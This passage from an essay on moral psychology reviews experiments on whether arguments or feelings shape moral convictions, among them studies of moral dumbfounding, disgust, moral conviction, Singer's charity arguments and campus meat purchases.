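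A few successful campaigns can't show that argument always needs protest. That would require comparing them with places where people made the same arguments but did not organise. Laws against cruelty to animals are also a difficulty, since many countries have them even though animals cannot petition. Anderson could reply that people organised on the animals' behalf, but those people were not the victims, so something else must have convinced them, possibly an argument. Protest is also not a reliable guide to what is right, since segregationists marched too.

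King expected little from argument alone. He told the clergymen that direct action was meant to create so much tension that a city that had refused to negotiate would have to face the issue. On 10 May 1963, after weeks of marches and boycotts, Birmingham's business leaders agreed to begin desegregating. No major magazine had yet printed his letter. Most of its readers came to it later, and hardly any recorded what they had thought about segregation before reading it.

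## Laboratory and survey studies: how reasons and feelings change each other

Psychologists can ask people what they think before and after giving them a reason, which nobody did with King's readers. They can also provoke a feeling without giving a reason, for instance by seating people in a bad-smelling room, and see whether their moral judgements change. Much of this research grew out of a dispute over whether people reason their way to moral judgements or only defend judgements they have already made.

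### Haidt's model

Lawrence Kohlberg, the leading moral psychologist of the 1960s and 1970s, thought that moral judgement came from conscious reasoning. He gave people dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife, and studied the reasons they gave for their answers. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thought that such reasons usually came too late to affect the judgement. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) proposes that most moral judgements come from intuitions, which are quick evaluations that people make without being aware of any steps of reasoning. In this account, reasoning starts when someone asks for a justification. People then argue like lawyers for the judgement they have already made, while believing that they are weighing the question impartially.

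Haidt called this the social intuitionist model, and it has six links. Judith's intuition about the calves produces her judgement, and the judgement sends her looking for reasons. Her reasons may affect Martin by giving him an intuition. Her judgement may also affect him directly, since people tend to pick up the views of those around them. In the last two links, which Haidt thought were rarer, someone may reason their way to a judgement against their intuition, or may get a new intuition by thinking alone, perhaps by imagining themselves in another person's place.

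If Haidt is right, an argument can express a moral conviction but will seldom be its source. He offered his model as a plausible alternative to Kohlberg's, not an established fact. He also meant it only as a description of how people make moral judgments, and warned that people who follow their intuitions sometimes cause disasters.

Part of Haidt's case was that moral judgements can produce reasons as well as follow from them. Elliot Turiel and colleagues reported in 1991 that opponents of abortion generally believed that life begins at conception, and concluded that factual assumptions shape moral judgements. Haidt replied that a gut feeling against abortion might equally produce the belief about conception. He and two colleagues had questioned Americans and Brazilians about offensive acts that hurt nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most people agreed that nobody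 was hurt but still called the acts wrong. How much it would bother them to watch predicted their judgements better than what they said about harm.

People can invent reasons without noticing. *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, describes an experiment from the 1970s in which students chose between two old comedies showing on either side of a partition. Someone was already sitting in front of each screen, and one of them wore metal braces that suggested a disability. The students consistently preferred whichever film let them avoid the person with the braces. When both screens showed the same film, and taste in comedy was no excuse, they were much less likely to avoid that person. Even a made-up reason therefore affected how the students behaved.

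In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that even expert philosophers endorsed different general principles depending on the order in which they had read a set of dilemmas. The philosophers seem to have chosen principles to suit the judgements they had just made.

### Moral dumbfounding

In *Moral dumbfounding* (2000), Björklund, Haidt and Murphy reported interviews with about thirty students, which became the best-known evidence for the model. In one story they used, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The interviewer asked whether this was all right and then challenged every objection. The interviewer answered concerns about birth defects by pointing to the contraception, and told students who expected emotional damage that there had been none. According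 to Mercier and Sperber, the students gave nine reasons each on average, and the interviewer rejected them all.

At the start, 20% of the students said what Julie and Mark did was all right, and by the end 32% did. Many of the others laughed or stuttered, and said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. The researchers used the term "moral dumbfounding" for stubbornly keeping a moral judgement while being puzzled to find no reasons for it.

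Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, objected that the students had reasons and the interviewer refused to count them. Telling people that no harm followed does not make them believe it. In an older experiment, people read evidence about whether risk-takers make good firefighters, and most kept judging as if it were sound after learning that it was worthless. A student who thinks that incest damages families may likewise still believe that it harmed Julie and Mark, but it would be rude to say so again after the interviewer has twice insisted that it did not. Other students may have thought incest wrong whatever its effects, which is also a reason, though the interviewer did not accept it.

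Royzman and colleagues first asked 24 students how believable they found parts of the story. The students could mostly accept that the pair would keep their secret, but tended not to believe that the incest would be harmless. In a second study, participants showed all the signs of dumbfounding under questioning, including saying that they had no reasons, but later took that back. In a third, the researchers accounted for each person's beliefs about harm and about whether incest is wrong in itself, and could then classify almost no one as dumbfounded.

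*Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), a doctoral thesis by Cillian McHugh, points out that the direct evidence for dumbfounding had come from a single study. McHugh and three colleagues ran new interviews and computer versions of the task, and some of their participants admitted to having no reasons. In *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020), they answered Royzman by arguing that people who tick a reason on a list have not shown that their judgement rests on it. They therefore checked whether participants had mentioned the reason before seeing it on the list, and whether they applied it to other cases. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark because they might get hurt, but has no objection to boxing, fails the consistency test. Few participants passed all the tests on harm, and some dumbfounding reappeared.

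This test may be too strict, because people are often inconsistent about reasons they really do hold. For example, a father who smokes may sincerely forbid his son a motorbike because it is dangerous. So the true rate of dumbfounding is probably above Royzman's zero and well below the 68% that the original interviews suggest.

Dumbfounded people need not be irrational either. Mercier and Sperber imagine a man whose friend gives him a series of arguments that climate change is a hoax. He can't answer them, but he trusts that the scientists he relies on could, so he sensibly continues to believe in climate change. May and Kumar add that people can reach a judgement by reasoning they are unaware of, so someone who can't state a reason may still have had one. McPherson's example of the restaurant bill made a similar point about arguments in general.

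Arguments even changed some people's minds about Julie and Mark. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene gave people either a strong or a weak argument that the pair had done nothing wrong. The strong argument, which said that the aversion to incest is a product of evolution, made people more accepting if they had to think for two minutes before answering. Less charged questions are easier to settle by discussion. In a study of nine-year-olds that Mercier and Sperber describe, most thought that a boy who broke six cups by accident was naughtier than a boy who broke one while trying to get at some sweets. When two children who disagreed talked it over, they were five times more likely to agree that the boy who wanted the sweets was naughtier than to agree that the other boy was.

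### Disgust from an unrelated source

If feelings cause moral judgements, creating a feeling should change a judgement. In 2008 Simone Schnall and colleagues used a foul-smelling spray near some participants and sat others at a dirty desk, and reported that disgust made people's moral judgements more severe. Psychologists call a feeling *incidental* if it comes from something other than what the person is judging, such as a smell in the room, and *integral* if it comes from the thing itself, as Judith's horror at the pens does when she judges farming.

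Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies of incidental disgust in 2015 and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. At that size, a disgusted person has about a 53% chance of judging more harshly than someone who isn't disgusted, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect. The estimate fell to −0.01 when they allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Schnall and colleagues replied that the analysis had confirmed most of their findings and that its conclusions were wrong. The effect had looked strongest for tastes and smells, but in 2020 a group of laboratories repeated an experiment with a bitter drink on 1,137 people, about twenty times the original number, and found no clear effect.

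This counts against the idea that any passing feeling can produce a moral judgement, but not against a role for integral feelings. May and Kumar note that people report disgust at cheating and exploitation, which are not physically disgusting. They also describe evidence that disgust can follow a moral judgement. People who give up meat for moral reasons tend to become disgusted by it, and they don't seem to have been unusually squeamish beforehand. If Judith feels disgusted at the butcher's window a year from now, her conclusion may be part of the cause.

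### Fitting the argument to the stance

Seven American studies from 2025, with 3,431 participants in all, fit Haidt's comparison of moral reasoning to a lawyer. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance*, reports that Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues asked people about abortion and about whether sex work should be a crime. People on both sides said that preventing harm mattered a great deal to their position. But when a questionnaire measured their general moral values, how much they cared about harm did not predict which side they took. Caring about fairness predicted support for decriminalising sex work, and caring about purity predicted opposition.

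In two of the studies, participants read that decriminalising sex work either increases or reduces harm. Opponents who read that it increases harm rated harm as very important to their view. Opponents who read that it reduces harm gave harm less weight and other values more. In two other studies, Republicans and Democrats both judged that arguments about harm would work best on their political opponents. The researchers concluded that people often use such arguments strategically.

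Some of this has a more innocent explanation. Two people may care equally about harm but disagree about which law causes more of it, in which case caring about harm would not predict which side they are on. Suppose a woman opposes decriminalisation on the grounds of harm, then learns that it reduces harm and still opposes it. If she now says that her view does not rest on harm, she is probably right. Her earlier account of her view is more doubtful, but she may have offered the argument about harm sincerely and been mistaken about how much it mattered to her. A person can therefore misrepresent their own conviction in an argument without lying.

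### Belief and feeling in five experiments

Bucciarelli and Johnson-Laird (2019), in *Emotions and beliefs about morality can change one another*, argue that reasoning and emotion run on separate systems in the mind, each of which can affect the other, and that neither always comes first. Haidt's model implies that changing people's feelings about a moral claim changes how strongly they believe it. A rival theory, which compares morality to an unconscious grammar, implies that changing the belief changes the feeling. Bucciarelli and Johnson-Laird predicted that both effects would occur.

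Their participants, psychology students in Turin, rated how strongly they believed various assertions, from "impossible" to "certain", and how they felt about them, from "I loathe this idea" to "I love this idea". Some assertions were moral, such as "Prison should re-educate criminals", and others were factual, such as "Car-pooling helps to limit pollution".

| Experiment | Students | Task | Result |
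|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | One group rated belief and another rated feeling, for 34 moral and 33 factual assertions | Correlation 0.68 for moral, 0.12 for factual |
| 2 | 20 | Each student rated both, for moral and factual assertions with matching content | 0.82 for moral, 0.23 for factual |
| 3 | 20 | Each student rated both, for 48 moral assertions | 0.90 |
| 4 | 32 | Rated belief before and after recalling a pleasant or unpleasant event | Belief rose from 3.16 to 3.51, or fell from 3.03 to 2.86 |
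| 5 | 32 | Rated feeling before and after thinking of a reason to believe or disbelieve | Liking rose from 2.75 to 2.93, or fell from 2.94 to 2.67 |

The correlation is Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. A tau of 0.68 means that, for any two of the moral assertions picked at random, there is roughly an 84% chance that the one people believed more is also the one they liked more. For the factual assertions in the first experiment, the chance was about 56%, little better than the 50% expected if the rankings were unrelated. Because the factual assertions had covered a narrower range of feelings, the researchers ran the test again with 20 more students and a wider range, but the correlation was still only 0.09. The second experiment kept the subject matter the same by using pairs such as "Advanced countries are democracies" and "Advanced countries should be democracies",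 and adding "should" was enough to bring the correlation back.

The pattern is striking for such small samples, but part of it may come from the wording of the scale. Loving the idea that prisons should re-educate criminals is very close to agreeing with it, so the students may have answered nearly the same question twice. Bucciarelli and Johnson-Laird reply that people can say without contradiction that it is right to pay income tax and that they don't like doing it. But someone who hates paying tax may still love the idea that everybody ought to pay. It is less clear whether someone could firmly believe that idea and also loathe it, and an expressivist would expect such cases to be rare.

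In the fourth experiment, the students first rated how strongly they believed six moral assertions. They then wrote about a very pleasant event connected with each of three assertions, and a very unpleasant event connected with each of the other three. Pleasant memories raised belief by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and unpleasant ones lowered it by half as much. For the claim that you should behave as you feel like behaving, one student remembered dancing with some children whom her friends were avoiding. She later learned that the children had psychological problems, and was glad she had danced with them.

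Her gladness may have strengthened her belief in the rule, but the events themselves may also have strengthened it. She had followed her inclination once and it had turned out well, which is some evidence for the rule. Bucciarelli and Johnson-Laird think this explanation is unlikely, partly because of Hume's gap between facts and moral conclusions, but they admit it is possible. Hume's gap gives little reason to doubt it, since a person who already thinks that good results count in favor of a rule can learn from one good result.

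The fifth experiment reversed the procedure. Students rated how they felt about assertions such as "One should be dishonest with dishonest people", wrote down a reason to believe or disbelieve each one, and rated their feelings again. Reasons against the assertions made students like them less. Reasons in favor had a smaller effect, which was not statistically reliable across participants. A single reason, which students had to think up on request and might not have found convincing, changed their feelings by about a quarter of a point at most. This supports the claim that reasons can change feelings, but does not come close to showing that an argument can produce a feeling as strong as Judith's.

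Later studies suggest that the correlation between belief and liking is not peculiar to morality. Bucciarelli and Johnson-Laird, in *Emotion, Belief, and the Words of the Law*, list the same correlation for table manners, for prudent advice such as "You should chew before swallowing", and for recommendations such as "You should visit museums". They then tested 18 rules from the Italian Civil Code on 20 students, and found a correlation of 0.56 for the rules and 0.17 for matching statements of fact. Among 20 others who knew where the rules came from, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.17. Few people have deep convictions about museums or the duties of a building's administrator, so the link between belief and liking seems to go with the word "should" and can't be what makes a moral conviction special.

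The study of the Civil Code also reports correlations for each student. In its first experiment, these averaged 0.42 for the legal rules and 0.25 for the facts, a much narrower gap than the one between 0.56 and 0.17. Averaging across people smooths out individual differences, so the very high figures of 2019 describe a group's shared opinions better than any one person's.

### Coherence and counterexamples

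Both of those causal experiments changed one thing and measured one other. When people think about a whole case, more of their views seem to change. Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon showed in 1999 that deciding a lawsuit changes how people see its separate arguments. Their participants first gave opinions on several general points, such as whether an internet message board is more like a newspaper or a telephone, and their views were mixed. They then judged a company's libel suit against a man who had criticized it on such a board. Afterwards, those who sided with the company thought nearly all the points favored the company, and those who sided with the man thought the reverse.

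Simon, Douglas Stenstrom and Stephen Read extended this to feelings in *The Coherence Effect* (2015), using a case of alleged academic misconduct. People's readings of the evidence, their verdicts and their emotions towards those involved shifted to fit one another. The paper explains this by treating the mind as a network of beliefs and feelings that support or conflict with each other. The network settles into the state with the least conflict, so influence runs both ways between premises and conclusion.

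Neil, the pig farmer, had several ways of making his opinions about Martin's argument consistent. The coherence effect suggests that whichever he chooses, he will change other opinions too. If he rejects the conclusion, he may also come to think that pigs suffer less than he had supposed, that a taste matters more, and that Martin is rather smug. He will then feel that several independent considerations support his verdict, although the verdict helped to produce them. Judith could make the same mistake. People can guard against it by writing down how plausible each premise seems before they learn what it is supposed to prove.

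People can also have good reason to reject a premise because they reject the conclusion. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015), Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel tested a principle that their participants strongly endorsed, roughly that one should do whatever saves the most lives. Participants read a dilemma in which nearly everyone rejects what the principle requires. In the best-known dilemma of this kind, a surgeon could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five. Considering one such dilemma lowered participants' belief in the principle, and their belief was still lower several hours later.

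This is modus tollens, and it resembles what Rawls recommended, except that the participants did it without any training. It also counts against the view that people use reasons only to defend what they already think, since the participants became less confident in a principle they liked. The experiment doesn't show whether feeling caused the change. Most people find the surgeon's plan horrifying, and that horror may have made the counterexample so effective, but participants could also have calmly noticed that two of their opinions conflicted.

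### Surveys of moral conviction

Most of these experiments used stories or assertions that the researchers had chosen, and the participants may not have cared about them much. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and her colleagues have studied moral convictions by letting participants decide which of their own views count as moral. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard questions. Participants rate how far their feelings about an issue are connected to their core moral beliefs or convictions, and how far those feelings rest on fundamental questions of right and wrong, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much").

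A strong attitude is not always a moral one. A football fan may be certain that the club should sack its manager, and think about little else, without believing that keeping him would be immoral. The researchers therefore measure certainty, importance and extremity separately from moral conviction, which predicts things that the other three do not. In an analysis of 21 issues across three studies, the more people saw a view as a moral conviction, the more they took it to be objectively true (a correlation of 0.50, from about 4,700 responses) and to hold in every culture (0.44). These results remained after the researchers controlled for attitude strength.

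People with moral convictions are also less willing to defer. In 2006 a US Supreme Court ruling left states free to let doctors help patients die. The strength of people's moral conviction about assisted suicide, not how legitimate they had thought the Court beforehand, best predicted whether they thought the decision fair. In an experiment by Elizabeth Mullen and Janice Nadler, participants read about a legal decision and then filled in a questionnaire with a borrowed pen. Those who had read a decision that went against their moral convictions were more likely to steal the pen.

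Moral conviction also helps people resist their peers. People usually move towards the majority's opinion, partly to be liked and partly because they think the majority may know better. Skitka and colleagues report that moral conviction protects people against both pressures, even when they have to disagree in public. Less attractively, people with strong convictions about a defendant's guilt thought his death equally fair whether the state had executed him after a trial or a vigilante had killed him before it. Those with strong moral convictions also sit further away from someone who disagrees with them.

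Skitka and colleagues describe evidence that people with moral convictions resist arguments about costs and practicalities but are more readily persuaded by arguments that appeal to moral principles. If so, Judith is unlikely to persuade a committed opponent by pointing out that lentils are cheap. She might do better with a premise like Rachels', that causing suffering needs a good enough reason.

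### How an attitude becomes a conviction

Moralization is the process by which a preference becomes a moral conviction. Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt (2018), in *Attitude moralization*, review two experiments and a field study designed to observe this process. In the experiments, participants had to say as quickly as they could whether a picture or a word had appeared on a screen. Some saw pictures of aborted fetuses, and others saw pictures of cruelty to animals, office furniture or overflowing toilets. The pictures appeared for either 14 milliseconds, too briefly for people to know what they had seen, or 250 milliseconds. The participants then answered questions about abortion in what they thought was a separate study.

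Participants' moral conviction about abortion rose only if they had seen the pictures of fetuses for long enough to recognise them. The importance they attached to the issue did not change. A second experiment gave the same result, and participants' reported disgust statistically accounted for the rise in conviction, while their anger and their beliefs about harm did not.

Skitka and colleagues infer that moralization needs integral emotion, meaning emotion about the issue itself, and that neither a quick intuition nor a judgement about harm is enough. The results with the toilet pictures do show that disgust alone was not enough. But a picture of a fetus also conveys information about what an abortion involves, which a viewer may consider morally relevant, so it is hard to tell from such an experiment how much of the change the feeling alone produced.

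The field study surveyed Americans in September 2012 and again in the week before the presidential election. Enthusiasm for their own candidate and hostility towards the other predicted which people would come to see their preferences as moral convictions. Fear did not predict this, and neither did the harm or benefit they expected from either candidate's victory. Skitka and colleagues report that the influence also ran the other way, since people who began with more moral conviction later felt more enthusiasm and hostility, and expected more harm if the candidate they opposed won.

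Eating meat may be different. Matthew Feinberg and colleagues ran three studies in 2019, one with students on a psychology course that stressed animal welfare and two with members of the public who watched videos about meat production over several sessions. People who came to see meat as a moral issue felt more disgust and guilt, but they also recognised more harm and connected meat with moral beliefs they already held. Psychologists call this last step "moral piggybacking". Rachels asked readers to take the same step when he moved from perfume to meat. Some participants reacted against the videos and saw meat as less of a moral issue than before, perhaps because they enjoyed eating it too much.

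Skitka and colleagues suggest an explanation for the difference. Nearly all Americans know that other people regard abortion as a moral matter, so a shock is enough to strengthen a conviction that is already partly formed. Most have never thought of a sandwich in that way, and someone has to show them the connection first. On this account, arguments matter most when a conviction is first forming. Skitka and colleagues proposed this after seeing the results, though, and researchers would need to test both kinds of issue in the same experiment to confirm it.

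A conviction can also deepen when nobody has offered a reason for it. In *Attitude Moralization Within Polarized Contexts*, D'Amore, van Zomeren and Koudenburg (2021) studied the Dutch dispute over Zwarte Piet, Saint Nicholas's helper, who is traditionally played in blackface. All the participants opposed changing the character, and each read an invented news story about activists who wanted to change him because they thought he was racist. In one version the activists planned a friendly public debate, and in the other they planned intimidation and, if necessary, violence. The researchers ran the experiment three times, with 173, 155 and 495 people.

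In all three experiments, people who read about the threatening activists ended up with more moral conviction than those who read about the friendly ones, after adjusting for their initial conviction. The differences were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.17 on a five-point scale. In the largest experiment, conviction rose from 2.84 to 3.00 in the threatened group and barely changed in the other. In the two smaller experiments, part of the difference came from a drop in conviction among people who read about the friendly plan. Threatened participants also reported far more anger, contempt and disgust, and these feelings statistically accounted for the change.

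Neither story gave any new reason to keep Zwarte Piet. Activists' threats of violence are a reason to think badly of the activists, but they have no bearing on whether blackface is acceptable. Yet the threat made people surer that their own position was a moral one. The researchers did not assign the anger separately from the threat, so something else about the threat could have raised both the anger and the moral conviction. But many people will have noticed that an opinion feels more like a principle when they are attacked for it, which fits the result.

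Decety, Cohen and Cao (2025) review this research in *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* and conclude that moralization can begin with emotion, with a new link to an existing moral belief, or with both. They also warn that people tend to hold highly moralized views with great confidence, whether or not those views are accurate, and become less willing to look for information that might correct them. So when a person's feelings, confidence and reasons have all grown stronger together, the agreement among them does not prove that the person is right.

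### What people's reports of their feelings can show

Nearly all of these studies measured feelings by asking participants about them. A participant who ticks "I loathe this idea" may be wrong about what she feels, or she may be judging that the idea deserves loathing without feeling any herself. Bucciarelli and Johnson-Laird compare their ratings to people's descriptions of music, since listeners can tell that a piece is sad without feeling sad. The ratings can't distinguish feeling an emotion from judging that it is deserved, a distinction that Hitchcock's account of emotions as conclusions also relied on.

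The survey questions on moral conviction have a similar limit. Respondents rate how far their feelings are connected to their moral beliefs, and someone with mild feelings could truthfully answer "very much". A high score therefore shows that a person classes a view as moral, but not that they hold a moral conviction in the full sense, which includes strong feeling and a readiness to act. High scores do tend to go with strong feeling and a readiness to act. Skitka and colleagues cite a study in which people with stronger moral convictions sweated more when they thought about political issues, even after allowing for how important and extreme their views were. But people sweat from embarrassment as well as outrage, so the sweating doesn't show which emotion they felt.

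People are probably better at reporting that they feel something than at reporting why. May and Kumar describe an experiment in which people's judgements of moral dilemmas depended partly on whether the harm involved physical contact, and participants could not always identify what had influenced them. The students who preferred whichever comedy was further from the person with braces would presumably have explained their choice by talking about the comedies. Rachels and Judith may likewise be wrong about what changed them. An experimenter can avoid relying on such explanations by giving some people the argument, others the picture and others neither, and then comparing what they do.

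## Experiments on whether arguments change opinions and actions

Most experiments of this kind have used either Rachels' argument about meat or Peter Singer's argument about poverty. Singer wrote his in 1971, while people in East Bengal were dying from lack of food, shelter and medical care, and published it the following year. If he walked past a shallow pond and saw a child drowning in it, he said, he ought to wade in and pull the child out. His clothes would get muddy, but that hardly matters when a child is about to die. His argument is roughly this:

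1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are very bad.
2. If people can prevent something very bad without giving up anything nearly as important, they ought to do it.
3. By giving money to aid agencies, people can prevent such suffering and death without giving up anything nearly as important.
4. Therefore, people ought to give money to aid agencies.

The pond example supports line 2. Singer thought it made no moral difference whether the child was ten yards away or on another continent. Someone can agree about the pond and still reject line 2, because the pond example requires only one rescue, while line 2 requires people to keep giving until they have little left to spare. Like Rachels with the civet cats, Singer starts from a case that readers already feel strongly about.

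### Donations after an argument or a photograph

Charities tend to rely on photographs. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave more after seeing a picture of Rokia, a poor girl in Mali, than after reading how many people needed help. People gave less when the picture came with the figures. In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (2020), Lindauer, Mayorga, Singer and colleagues asked whether a philosophical argument would raise donations more than the figures had.

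They recruited 1,260 Americans online and analysed the answers of the 975 who passed checks on attention and speed. Each participant had a chance of winning $100 and said in advance how much of it they would give to a highly rated poverty charity. Before deciding, one group read a version of the pond argument that included the claim that evolution probably explains why nearby children affect us more than distant ones. Another saw a photograph of a girl in Chad called Aisha. Two groups got both appeals, in different orders, and a fifth group got neither.

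People who saw no appeal pledged $35.66 on average. Those who read the argument pledged $41.83, and those who saw the photograph pledged $45.51. The researchers had expected the photograph followed by the argument to work best, but that group pledged $43.94. The group that read the argument before seeing the photograph pledged $47.40, which was not reliably more than the others. Unlike the figures in the Rokia experiment, the argument didn't cancel the effect of the photograph.

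The evidence of an effect is fairly strong for the photograph but borderline for the argument. Lindauer and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look only for an increase. If the argument had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 3.6% of the time, under the usual 5% limit. A two-tailed test, which also allows for a decrease, would double this to about 7%, and the 95% confidence interval for the argument's effect includes zero. The researchers had registered their prediction of an increase beforehand, which is a reasonable defence of the one-tailed test. But arguments for giving can also put people off, as one of the studies of meat suggests.

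Both appeals also opened with the same paragraph about children who suffer from malnutrition, malaria and cholera, and the group that saw no appeal did not read it. So the paragraph might have raised the pledges even if the pond example had no effect.

When participants rated their feelings after pledging, those who had read the argument were slightly more upset than those who had seen no appeal, and about as upset as those who had seen Aisha. They were barely more likely to agree that they had a moral responsibility to help children in severe poverty (3.34 against 3.28, a difference that could easily be due to chance). This is odd, since the argument was meant to establish that responsibility. Across the whole sample, pledges correlated more strongly with feeling responsible (0.40) than with being upset (0.16). So if the argument raised pledges, it seems to have done so without persuading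 many people of its conclusion, perhaps because most of those who could accept it already did.

### A contest for the best argument

Eric Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and Joshua May had failed several times to write philosophical arguments that would increase donations, though stories about children rescued by charities worked well. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman wondered whether the arguments had not been good enough, so they offered $1,000, half of it for charity, to anyone who could write a better one. Entries had to be fairly dry, without much story or emotion.

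About a hundred people entered. Schwitzgebel writes in Nautilus that he and Cushman tried twenty of the entries on about 2,500 people, then tested the best five again. Around 335 new participants read each of these, and 471 others read part of a school science textbook. All of them had a one-in-ten chance of receiving $10 and could promise some of it to charity. Readers of the textbook gave $2.58 on average, and readers of the five arguments gave between $3.32 and $3.98. Since the second round used new participants, luck in the first round can't explain the difference. These were the best five entries, though, so a typical argument would probably do worse. The sums were also small, because with a one-in-ten chance of being paid, promising an extra dollar costs ten cents on average.

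Singer and Matthew Lindauer wrote the winning entry. It was about trachoma, an eye infection that slowly blinds children in hot, dusty places with poor hygiene, and it went roughly like this:

1. A gift of $25 can prevent someone from going blind.
2. Most of us would pay at least $25,000, if we could afford it, to stop our own child going blind.
3. The suffering of a child in a poor country matters more than a thousandth as much as the suffering of our own child.
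4. Therefore, it is good to give to agencies that prevent blindness from trachoma.

The numbers are chosen to fit, since $25 is a thousandth of $25,000. The conclusion, that giving is good, is also much milder than the one Singer drew from his pond example, because someone could accept it without thinking they had done wrong by keeping the money.

This argument probably isn't free of emotion. It follows the rules by naming no child and telling no story, but readers have to consider what they would pay to save their own child's sight, which few parents could do calmly. In another finalist, Adriano Mannino asked readers whether they would press a button that gave them $10 and put four children at risk of malaria, then told them that keeping the $10 they might win was very similar. Feeling guilty at this comparison is probably a sign that a reader has understood the argument.

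In both cases the feeling comes from thinking about a premise. A reader judging what it is worth to prevent a child from going blind has to consider how bad blindness would be for the child. Judith did much the same when she weighed a taste against a life in a pen. An experimenter who wanted to test the argument without the feeling might have to remove the premise too.

*Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) compared stories and arguments in four experiments. People in all the groups that read a story, and in some of the groups that read an argument, tended to give about $1 more out of $10 than people who read a neutral text. The effect seems to have depended on narrative transportation, which is how far a text absorbs its readers and engages their emotions and imagination. This is uncertain because the researchers couldn't control how absorbed people became, and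 generous people may be more easily absorbed by a text about children in need. Still, the result suggests that effective arguments may work in much the same way as stories.

### What students bought for lunch

The studies of meat eating measured behavior closer to ordinary life. In the first, Schwitzgebel and colleagues divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read Rachels' essay and discussed it for fifty minutes with a teaching assistant, and could also watch an eleven-minute video that included footage from factory farms. The other group did the same with an article by Singer about charity and a video about hunger. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for purchases that 495 of the students made before and after the class.

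Two of the researchers, Singer and Bradford Cokelet, expected students to buy less meat, but Schwitzgebel says in a blog post, *Yep, It Replicates!* (2021), that he expected no effect. The students did not know that anyone would look at their receipts, so they couldn't have been avoiding meat to please their teachers.

Schwitzgebel was wrong. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be full meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied the ethics of eating meat, and stayed at 52% in the other group. In an anonymous questionnaire, 43% of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the second. The researchers also sent students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. In both groups, only 10% of the vouchers used went on a meal without meat, but this was a weak test because two-thirds of the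 students never used theirs.

Singer's article on charity was less effective. Students who had studied it were less inclined than the others to say that they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries. They may have resented being challenged. Or they may have learned how broadly Singer defines luxuries, which for him include $200 a month on restaurant meals, and answered more honestly than students who took the word to mean things like yachts.

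The first study left two doubts, because more than half of the students who studied meat had watched at least part of the video and all of their teaching assistants were vegetarians. In the follow-up, Schwitzgebel and colleagues had 730 students read and discuss Rachels' essay, showed the video in only about half of the classes, and used mostly teaching assistants who ate meat. They could match receipts to only 113 of these students, whom they compared with 226 students from outside the course.

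| Study | Group | Meat in all purchases | Meat in purchases of $4.99 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Essay on meat, optional video | 28% to 25% | 52% to 45% |
| First | Article on charity | 28% to 29% | 52% to 52% |
| Follow-up | Essay and video | 30% to 21% | 51% to 37% |
| Follow-up | Essay without video | 30% to 25% | 50% to 47% |
| Follow-up | No instruction | 31% to 30% | 52% to 53% |

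The video made no detectable difference to what students thought. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 35% to 51% in the classes that saw it, and from 37% to 56% in those that didn't. Students could also pledge anonymously to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 36% did so in classes with the video, compared with 41% in classes without it.

Purchases fell more among students who had seen the video. Among those who hadn't, the fall in all purchases only just reached statistical significance, and the fall in larger purchases did not reach it. But the estimated effects in the two groups overlap a great deal, so the results don't show that the video added anything. They are too weak to support the conclusion that arguments change opinions and pictures change behaviour. Schwitzgebel and colleagues cautiously conclude that the essay and discussion can reduce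 meat purchases in classes without the video. Even those classes included more than argument, since Rachels' essay describes the calves, and what classmates said may have influenced students.

Hardly anyone seems to have become a vegetarian. In the first study, the researchers checked every purchase by the 38 regular customers who bought the least meat after the class. They found one student who had apparently given up meat since the class and one who had never bought any. Most of the change came from many students buying meat a little less often. By Rachels' argument, every purchase of factory-farmed meat is wrong, so a student who accepts the conclusion but cuts down from five burgers a week to four has not done what it requires. But people often change gradually, and the receipts probably covered too few weeks for most students to show a complete change.

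It is unclear how long such changes last. The first study found no sign of the effect fading over several weeks. Andrew Jalil and colleagues tracked 49,289 lunch and dinner purchases by 215 students at Occidental College over an academic year. Some of the students had heard a talk of about 55 minutes on how meat affects the climate and health. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, the share of these students' meals containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. Jalil's team, however, reported in 2023 that a reduction had lasted three years. Because the talk covered health as well as the climate, some of these students may have changed their diets without any moral reason.

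### Ethics professors and ethics students

An hour of ethics can change what students eat, but Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethicists behaved no better than other professors. The behaviour they compared included giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails, keeping in touch with their mothers, returning library books and not littering. They also looked at which German professors joined the Nazi party in the 1930s.

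Studying ethics may still affect people's behaviour, despite these results. Perhaps people who are worried about their own behaviour go into ethics, and would have behaved worse without it. Eddy Nahmias has suggested that professors had already made any changes as undergraduates. Schwitzgebel's own explanation is that people mostly try to be about as good as those around them. An ethicist whose colleagues all eat meat at the department lunch will probably eat it too, while a student who sees half a class pledge to avoid meat may come to see avoiding it as more normal. Meat may also be a special case. When Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019, ethicists again behaved no better on most matters, but they reported eating less meat.

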